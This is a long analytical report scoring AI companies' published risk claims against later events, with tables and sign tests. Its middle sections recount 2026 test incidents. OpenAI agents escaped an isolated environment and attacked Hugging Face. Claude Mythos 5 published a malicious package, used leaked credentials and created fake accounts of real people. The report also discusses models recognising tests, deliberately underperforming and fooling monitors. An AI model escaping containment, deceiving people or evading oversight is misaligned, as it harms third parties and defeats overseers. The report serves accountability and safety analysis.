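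One result came close to an item on the February list, a study showing that a deliberately misaligned model could evade all of Anthropic's tests and still follow one of the eight routes. Before the April report, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after people had used it in several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's tests missed the model, but its monitors caught it, so the model would probably not have got far in practice. Anthropic called the failure consistent with its view that tests can miss rare behaviour. That is fair, but the failure also supports METR's doubts about how much a clean test result proves.

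thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a broader criticism of the policy behind these reports. A company that has only to produce a "self-convincing safety case" can always do so if the stakes are high enough, and Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances. METR's reviews are a partial answer, since they show that people outside the company, with access to private evidence, also thought the risk very low. They do not show that Anthropic would have published a worse rating if its evidence had called for one.

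### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete argument of this kind from another leading developer. OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's claims about Gemini 3 Pro, described in earlier sections, are narrower because they concern only what a model can do. Neither company was estimating the overall chance that its models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions.

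Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. The assessment was METR's, so it does not provide a rating by OpenAI or Google that could be checked against events.

This gap makes comparisons between companies unfair to Anthropic, which published its reasoning in enough detail for others to find mistakes. No one can show that a developer rated this risk too low if it never rated the risk at all.

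### Verdicts on the ratings and their support

| Claim by Anthropic | Verdict | Quality of the support | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low (October 2025) | Cannot be resolved: no catastrophe followed, but the claim has no time limit | METR agreed, with doubts about some of the evidence | None |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low (February 2026) | Cannot be resolved, for the same reason | METR agreed but found several supporting claims weak | None |
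| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals (February 2026) | Cannot be resolved | METR was uncertain | None |
| Training did not directly shape how the models' reasoning appears (February 2026) | Not borne out: a technical error exposed reasoning to the scoring programs | Anthropic had not noticed the error | Optimistic |
| Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low (February 2026) | Cannot be resolved, though later tests supported it | Inadequate, according to METR | None |
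| Risk from Mythos Preview is very low but higher than before (April 2026) | Cannot be resolved | Anthropic admitted errors in training, monitoring, testing and security | None |

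## The test incidents of 2026 and the revised ratings

Much of Anthropic's argument for rating misalignment risk "very low" was that nobody had seen its models do serious harm. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models had happened months earlier.

Both companies had been testing how well their models could hack. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides secret information on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, or leaves them alone when it can.

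### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its test in an environment it had isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The models were running as about 1,200 agents, copies that work through a task by themselves. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

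The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Four breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It began the review on 23 July, had found three break-ins by the next day, and found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew.

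| Model | What it did | Did it stop when the target seemed real? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | No: it assumed the real company was part of the exercise |
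| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | No: it persuaded itself that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, eventually |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. In the fictional company's files, the model read that an employee regularly installed a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, then found a free email service. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but by then a security company's scanner had installed it and leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the security company's database.

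Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case and about three to find the earliest of the others. The two victims it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring hardening its own systems and monitoring the agents its staff used, but it usually reviewed only a sample of the records from tests, after they had finished.

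### The UK institute's runs

AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so the runs tested only whether the model would stay within the exercise. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

In the worst case, between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise and wrongly concluded that a software project on GitHub belonged to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the model created fake accounts in the names of real people and used them to vouch for it. The volunteer refused again, and the session ran out of time. AISI reported the incident on 4 August.

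Anthropic then replayed the run many times from a point before the attack. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. When the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed, that rate fell to 13%. But once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 abandoned it in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

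Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but other models have behaved this way too. Kumari mentions a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark. AISI also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation before the model's release, with its cyber filters off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that this version attacked software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, METR (2026) found no sign in an initial scan that any agent had hacked an outside party during METR's own tests.

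### Tests without product safeguards

The Claude models in all these incidents ran without the cyber filters Anthropic puts on its general products, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. The models had still been through safety training. The incidents are evidence of how well developers contain models in tests and how the models behave without the filters, but they do not directly show what a customer could do with a released product. Anthropic later tested the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied.

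This reassurance is limited in two ways. Approved security partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber filters, so the product they use is much like the tested model. Anthropic's misalignment ratings also cover what models do inside the company, where filters are often off. A break-in during an internal test is far less serious than a catastrophe, but it is the kind of unprompted harmful action those ratings were about.

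### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misinformed about the internet and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It conceded that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real, and that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal behaviour.

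By 31 August, Anthropic had blamed the incidents on poor security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its original account of what the models had believed, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

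Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. In one, Anthropic took the evidence that Mythos 5 had encountered online and showed it, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the other copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, which would give a model that trusted it a reason to doubt the evidence. The model's behavior in a second experiment is harder to excuse. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 could follow the rule but soon went back to what it had been doing. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier.

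Anthropic also revised the most hopeful part of its July account. The newest of the three models had stopped by itself, which Anthropic called "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", though it wanted more tests. In most of the later replays, that model kept attacking, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. The broader trend still has some support. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both newer models had correctly said beforehand that they thought the environment was simulated.

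In October Anthropic added that the fake accounts in AISI's test were a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its own evaluations.

The first explanation was too favourable to Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company also gave this explanation to Congress, in a letter that attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Anthropic still finds no sign that any model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, but its own research, published within six weeks, overturned the rest of the explanation.

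### How far the second search can be trusted

Before Anthropic disclosed the fourth case, the office of US Rep. Casar asked the company in a letter whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not have correctly affirmed this, because the AI agents it used in July to search about 141,000 test records had missed a set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found that set while gathering records for METR.

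The second search covered about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is a useful check. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance of catching all four, so its true success rate is probably above one half. But Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search, and unknown incidents may be harder to recognise. Using Claude as the reviewer is another weakness. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they raised no alarm because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

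That failure matters for the older ratings too, because Anthropic's risk formula treats misbehaviour and failed monitoring as separate terms. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of risky situations and a monitor misses 10% of harmful acts. If the two are unrelated, 0.1% of risky situations end in unnoticed harm. But if the reasoning that leads to the harmful acts also causes the monitor to miss half of them, 0.5% do. Monitors that see only the model's actions should be less vulnerable to this.

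### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic published its August risk report two weeks after disclosing the first three incidents, but the report covers only the period up to 15 July, as The Next Web notes. Anthropic started its search eight days after that date. In the report, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", focusing mostly on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. However, it reportedly thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

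Anthropic could leave every step of its argument unchanged and still have good reason to raise the rating if it trusted the argument less. A cautious forecaster should allow for the possibility that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. The total risk is then about 0.15% if the chance of a flaw is 1%, and about 0.59% if it is 10%.

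The report's table of contents lists four ways the argument might fail: models may be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic thinks, their abilities may jump as the models grow, they may recognise tests more often, and they may have dangerous tendencies that appear only in unusual situations. METR had raised some of these worries in March.

So the new rating is not an admission that the old one was wrong. It applies to more capable models, and Anthropic did not revise its misalignment ratings from February and April. It was more explicit about biological weapons, saying that the earlier risk had in fact been "low" because of the gap in its filters. But if Anthropic was right in August to give its argument a 10% chance of a serious flaw, it should probably have given it more than 1% in February, when much the same argument relied on less evidence. The change is at least an admission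 that Anthropic had been too confident.

The incidents make that more likely. In February, Anthropic had listed findings that would undermine its case for Opus 4.6, including a model that had passed its tests attempting an unexpected and seriously harmful action. Mythos 5 came close to fitting that description, and Anthropic wrote in September that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". When METR agreed with the "very low" rating in March, it gave some weight to Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of that model had already broken into real systems in January, though in a test and without filters. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but METR would presumably have been less reassured if anyone had known about the January incident.

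### METR's October review

In October, METR reviewed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

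This is modest support, because the reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but not whether the evidence was complete. As in March, Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR has a separate agreement to investigate the four break-ins, with wide access to records and staff. No findings from that investigation were public by early November.

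### Lower confidence about automated research

In the same August report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as the previous rating, held with noticeably less conviction because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. The rating may instead have risen slightly, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised a "very low" claim in the February report.

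Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

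In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation with much greater access. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which is consistent with its view that the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

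The interval around the estimate of 1.9 is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below 2. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic finished training after July, so the August statement may have been correct at the time. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has now been crossed. In the filing for its sale of shares that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

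Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

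If Anthropic did underestimate the acceleration, so did some independent experts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times.

### Models that recognise tests

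METR had already warned in March that models may behave better when they know they are being tested. In the August report, Anthropic said that its models had recognised some tests and changed their behaviour, and might do so more consistently than its researchers could detect. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model could therefore hide bad behaviour or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also thought that its models might understand its monitoring better than its researchers believed.

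If a model recognises most of its tests, a clean result can be very weak evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in 5% of realistic situations, and a developer gives it 100 independent tests. If the model mistakes them all for real use, its chance of passing every one is 0.6%, so a clean record is strong evidence of good behaviour. If it recognises 90 of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other ten show how it would behave in real use. Its chance of passing all 100 is then 60%, and the developer couldn't tell from the clean record that it had recognised any of them.

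The break-ins involved the opposite mistake. The models treated the real internet as a test and did things there that some of them had said would be wrong in reality. Developers therefore cannot simply assume that models behave worse when they think nobody is watching. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

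These incidents weaken the test evidence behind the February and April ratings, but they don't show that the ratings were wrong. Anthropic had already given some caveats about the tests. The ratings also relied on what the models could not do, and the incidents weaken that part of the argument less, unless the models were deliberately underperforming.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The developers also slowed their own work out of caution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it stopped nearly all training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses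 internet curbs* (2026), traced this second pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is better evidence of caution than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before anyone outside the company had used the model. Nobody can tell whether a release would have done harm, but it was a realistic possibility, since earlier models with the same fault had attacked Hugging Face.

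Anthropic paused its cyber tests and some of its riskier training after July, and resumed most of both by the end of August. A more revealing pause came in April, before it knew of any break-in, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that rewarded cheating, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them.

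The April freeze was prudent, but it weakens Anthropic's February claim that training was unlikely to give Opus 4.6 dangerous goals. Anthropic had checked its training tasks for ones that might encourage a model to seek power, but the more immediate problem was tasks on which models learned to cheat. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models did not go as far in the same simulations, so flawed tasks may only partly explain the real incidents.

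David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October, saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He criticized the company's culture, but in the passages thezvi quotes, he does not call any claim in those reports false.

### Verdicts on containment, conduct and the new ratings

The beliefs about isolation were working assumptions more than published claims, but the safety of the tests depended on them. Anthropic's four break-ins count as one containment error because all four happened in the same partner's exercises and resulted from the same kind of mistake.

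| Claim | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test environment was sealed (assumed, July 2026) | Not borne out: agents escaped through an unknown flaw | Optimistic |
| Anthropic's test environments had no internet access (assumed, January to July 2026) | Not borne out | Optimistic |
| The break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (Anthropic, July 2026) | Partly borne out: the misconfiguration was real, but so were faults in the models | Optimistic |
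| Product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour (Anthropic, July 2026) | Borne out in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5's filters | None |
| Misalignment risk is "low" (Anthropic, August 2026) | Cannot be resolved, though METR agreed | None |
| AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research (Anthropic, August 2026) | Cannot be resolved: METR's later estimate was close to double | None |
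| GPT-6.1 Astra should not go to the public (OpenAI, September 2026, precautionary) | Cannot be resolved: the fault was real, but nobody knows what a release would have done | None |

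## Optimism, pessimism or noise in the record as a whole

A set of mistaken risk claims can contain bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction, or noise, which is scatter without a common direction. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each forecast when three kinds of misuse will begin. A is two years too early every time. B is three years too early once, three years too late once, and right once. Their records differ in how the average squared error divides up:

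Average squared error = bias² + variance (the noise)

This gives 4 = 2² + 0 for A and 6 = 0² + 6 for B. A could correct its forecasts by adding two years to each, but no fixed adjustment would improve B's. Only A's record would give reason to suspect that hopes or fears had distorted its judgement.

Few of the errors in the earlier sections can be quantified, but most can be classed as optimistic or pessimistic, which is enough for a rough test of whether the record as a whole leans one way.

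### Forty-eight claims in one table

The coding in this table was done for this report, and nobody outside has checked it. OpenAI's GPT-2 forecasts about news, faked posts and spam count as one because they shared a cause. "Other" marks claims that fit none of the five kinds defined at the start. A question mark means the error is doubtful because the developer only implied the claim or revealed it afterwards, because the error is slight, or because it depends on a disputable reading.

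| Claim | Date | Kind | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, faked posts and spam would follow GPT-2's full release (OpenAI) | Feb 2019 | Misuse forecast | Not borne out | Pessimistic? |
| Withholding GPT-2 would limit copies at first (OpenAI) | Feb 2019 | Safeguard claim | Partly borne out | Optimistic? |
| "Not sounding the alarm" yet (Clark, OpenAI) | Feb 2019 | Other reassurance | Borne out | None |
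| "No strong evidence of misuse so far" (OpenAI) | Nov 2019 | Other reassurance | Borne out | None |
| Disinformation would be a leading misuse of GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020–22 | Misuse forecast | Partly borne out | Pessimistic? |
| Spam and abusive role-play needed less preparation (OpenAI) | 2020–22 | Misuse forecast | Not borne out | Optimistic? |
| Limits on output length would curb misuse (OpenAI) | 2020–22 | Safeguard claim | Not borne out | Optimistic? |
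| OpenAI could detect and respond to misuse | Mar 2022 | Safeguard claim | Partly borne out | Optimistic |
| Language models would be useful for influence operations (Goldstein and colleagues) | Jan 2023 | Misuse forecast | Borne out | None |
| GPT-4's safeguards were "brittle in some cases" (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | Safeguard claim | Borne out | None |
| GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | Other reassurance | Borne out | None |
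| AI might supply "all the missing pieces" of a biological attack (Amodei, Anthropic) | Jul 2023 | Misuse forecast | Partly borne out | Pessimistic? |
| GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" (OpenAI) | Jan 2024 | Other reassurance | Borne out | None |
| GPT-4o was below "medium" for cyberattacks (OpenAI) | Aug 2024 | Threshold decision | Borne out | None |
| Signs of attachment to GPT-4o "appear benign" (OpenAI) | Aug 2024 | Other reassurance | Partly borne out | Optimistic? |
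| A GPT-4o update would be "fairly subtle" (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | Other reassurance | Not borne out | Optimistic? |
| Review and monitoring would prevent another Grok incident (xAI) | May 2025 | Safeguard claim | Not borne out | Optimistic? |
| GPT-5's biological safeguards were adequate (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | Safeguard claim | Partly borne out | Optimistic? |
| AI hacking would keep improving (Anthropic) | Before Nov 2025 | Misuse forecast | Borne out, but sooner than expected | Optimistic? |
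| Training did not directly shape how models' reasoning appears (Anthropic) | Feb 2026 | Other reassurance | Not borne out | Optimistic |
| Risk from help with biological weapons was "very low" (Anthropic) | Feb 2026 | Residual risk rating | Not borne out | Optimistic |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting software flaws (Anthropic) | Apr 2026 | Other warning | Borne out | None |
| Rivals would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months (Graham, Anthropic) | Apr 2026 | Other warning | Partly borne out | Optimistic? |
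| Anthropic's test environments had no internet access | Jan–Jul 2026 | Safeguard claim | Not borne out | Optimistic? |
| OpenAI's test environment was sealed | Jul 2026 | Safeguard claim | Not borne out | Optimistic? |
| The break-ins were closer to operational failure than misalignment (Anthropic) | Jul 2026 | Other reassurance | Partly borne out | Optimistic |
| Product filters would have blocked the break-ins (Anthropic) | Jul 2026 | Safeguard claim | Borne out | None |
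| Astra might have reached "Critical" (OpenAI) | Aug 2026 | Precautionary decision | Borne out | None |
| Six restrictions, on GPT-2, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra | 2019–2026 | Precautionary decisions | Cannot be resolved | None |
| Five ratings of the risk from misaligned models or automated research, and one supporting claim (Anthropic) | 2025–26 | Residual risk ratings | Cannot be resolved | None |
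| Four claims about how close models were to a threshold (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 2025–26 | Threshold decisions | Cannot be resolved | None |
| Four forecasts, about impersonation, racing, large-scale hacking and the spread of models like Mythos | 2019–2026 | Misuse and other forecasts | Cannot be resolved | None |

Of the 48 claims, 28 have an outcome clear enough to score. Ten of these contain no error, 15 err towards optimism and 3 towards pessimism. Fourteen of the 18 errors have a question mark because they are uncertain, and the other four are all optimistic. Some of the "no error" verdicts are uncertain too, because about half of them rest mainly on the developer's own tests or rulings, such as OpenAI's decision that Astra had indeed reached "Critical".

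### A sign test on the errors

The sign test ignores claims without an error and treats each error as a coin toss, equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic. Its result, *p*, is the chance that such tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. For 15 optimistic errors out of 18, *p* is about 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of an optimistic bias.

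But many of these errors, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. OpenAI's three mistakes about GPT-3 (on disinformation, spam and output limits) came from one set of priorities and include both optimistic and pessimistic errors, so together they show no clear lean. Anthropic's belief that its tests were offline and its first explanation of the break-ins concern the same events, so they should count as one error. Three other errors are slight: those about the effect of withholding GPT-2 and the timing of AI hacking, and Graham's forecast, which was off by about a month.

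Removing the slight errors and merging the related ones leaves 11 errors, 9 of them optimistic. The number of ways to get 9, 10 or 11 heads in 11 tosses is 55 + 11 + 1 = 67, out of 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences, so:

*p* = 2 × 67/2,048 ≈ 0.065

That is just above the usual 5% level, and the result is fragile. If another coder counted two of the nine optimistic errors as pessimistic, the split would be 7 to 4 and *p* would rise to about 0.55. If it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic could already have ruled out the danger behind their biological precautions of 2025, those two decisions would become pessimistic errors, making the split 9 to 4 and *p* about 0.27. Keeping only the four errors without a question mark gives a *p* of 0.125, the lowest possible with four errors.

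OpenAI and Anthropic made 10 of the 11 errors, and xAI made the other. The test therefore measures two companies' habits more than the whole industry's. Google DeepMind and Meta have no errors in the table, but that may only be because they published fewer checkable claims.

### Warnings and reassurances

The direction of the errors differed by type of prediction. Of the five mistaken misuse forecasts, three were pessimistic, because OpenAI and Amodei expected the harm too early or on too large a scale. All seven mistaken safeguard claims were optimistic.

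This pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the wording of a claim largely determines whether it can err towards optimism or pessimism. A developer that says a filter will stop an attack can be wrong only by being too optimistic, while one that predicts an attack will usually be wrong by being too pessimistic. The table contains 19 scored reassurances and 9 scored warnings. Even if developers overstated half of each, there would be about twice as many optimistic errors as pessimistic ones, and the sign test would show a bias that came only from the mix of claims.

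It is fairer to compare how often developers overstated each type of prediction. They overstated 13 of the 19 reassurances (68%) and 3 of the 9 warnings (33%). If they were equally likely to overstate both types, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 11% of the time. So the record leans towards optimism, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The developers' nine warnings show no consistent exaggeration and look more like noise. Three were too strong, four were right, and in two cases the danger arrived sooner than Anthropic had expected.

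All three pessimistic errors come from 2023 or earlier, and all 11 errors since then are optimistic. Developers may have become too confident as their products became more capable. The pattern may also arise because a reassurance can fail within days, as xAI's nearly did, while an exaggerated warning may take years to recognize. Several warnings and precautions from 2025 and 2026 are still unresolved, and some could turn out to be pessimistic errors.

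### Successes and failures that nobody counts

The 48 claims entered the table because they were famous, because something went wrong, or because a developer published enough detail to check, so they are not a random sample. A typical claim attracts much less attention. For example, the table omits Google's report in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, machine-learning research or deceptive alignment. Google did find a significant increase in cyber abilities, so it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

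Adding 50 such rulings that held would not change the sign test result, since the test ignores correct claims, but it would lower the share of overstated reassurances from 68% (13 of 19) to 19% (13 of 69). The 68% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often developers' reassurances fail.

Safeguards that work are similarly hard to count. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, but the table lists its ability to detect misuse only once, as an optimistic error. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covered a refusal that worked as intended, which the public knows about only because OpenAI disclosed it.

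Uneven publicity can create an apparent bias where none exists. Suppose a developer makes 20 optimistic and 20 pessimistic errors, and outsiders notice 60% of the optimistic ones, because they lead to visible failures, but only 20% of the pessimistic ones. The public record will contain about 12 optimistic errors and 4 pessimistic ones. A sign test on those 16 gives a *p* of about 0.08, which is slightly weaker evidence of bias than the 9-to-2 split above.

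Concealment works in the opposite direction. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's missing biological filters and its training error because Anthropic disclosed them. A less candid company could have made the same mistakes and appeared to have a better record. There is no reliable way to tell which effect is larger, so the table can't be used to estimate the true balance of errors.

### Risks named in 460,000 model cards

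One way to avoid relying on famous cases is to collect every document of a given type. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers all 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risk, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, including duplicates. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these into categories, and compared them with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 harmful incidents from a database of news reports.

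| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together made up about half of the incidents. Malicious use was the risk they overlooked most. Among malicious uses, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of all incidents, about twice the share of disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. In its early preparations for GPT-3, OpenAI similarly concentrated on political content and underestimated spam.

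However, the percentages measure attention and must add up to 100, so a developer that writes a great deal about bias will have a low share for fraud even if it thinks fraud very likely. Copying distorts the figures further, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others and a few popular texts count many times. The risk sections and the incidents also come from different groups. Anyone can publish on Hugging Face, and most of these developers are not frontier companies, while the incidents involve every sort of AI, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the incident database may reflect the biases of news coverage. The study is good evidence that developers and researchers both neglected misuse that depends on human deception, but much weaker evidence that developers are optimistic about risk overall.

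### Outsiders who shared the early fears

A developer's interests cannot be the only explanation for its mistakes if people with less at stake make the same ones. Outside researchers shared OpenAI's early fears about propaganda. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) warned that, without safeguards, it was "likely" that people would weaponise such models efficiently and with little experimentation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) predicted that a model like GPT-3 might greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation and expand its reach. Language models have reduced the work as predicted, but most known campaigns have still reached few people.

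These forecasts were not fully independent of OpenAI's. The radicalisation study depended on access OpenAI gave to academics, and its researchers had earlier tested GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners. OpenAI and its outside experts may have made the same mistake because they read and advised one another. That would explain the error without any commercial motive, but it also means their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

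### Outside forecasts about biology

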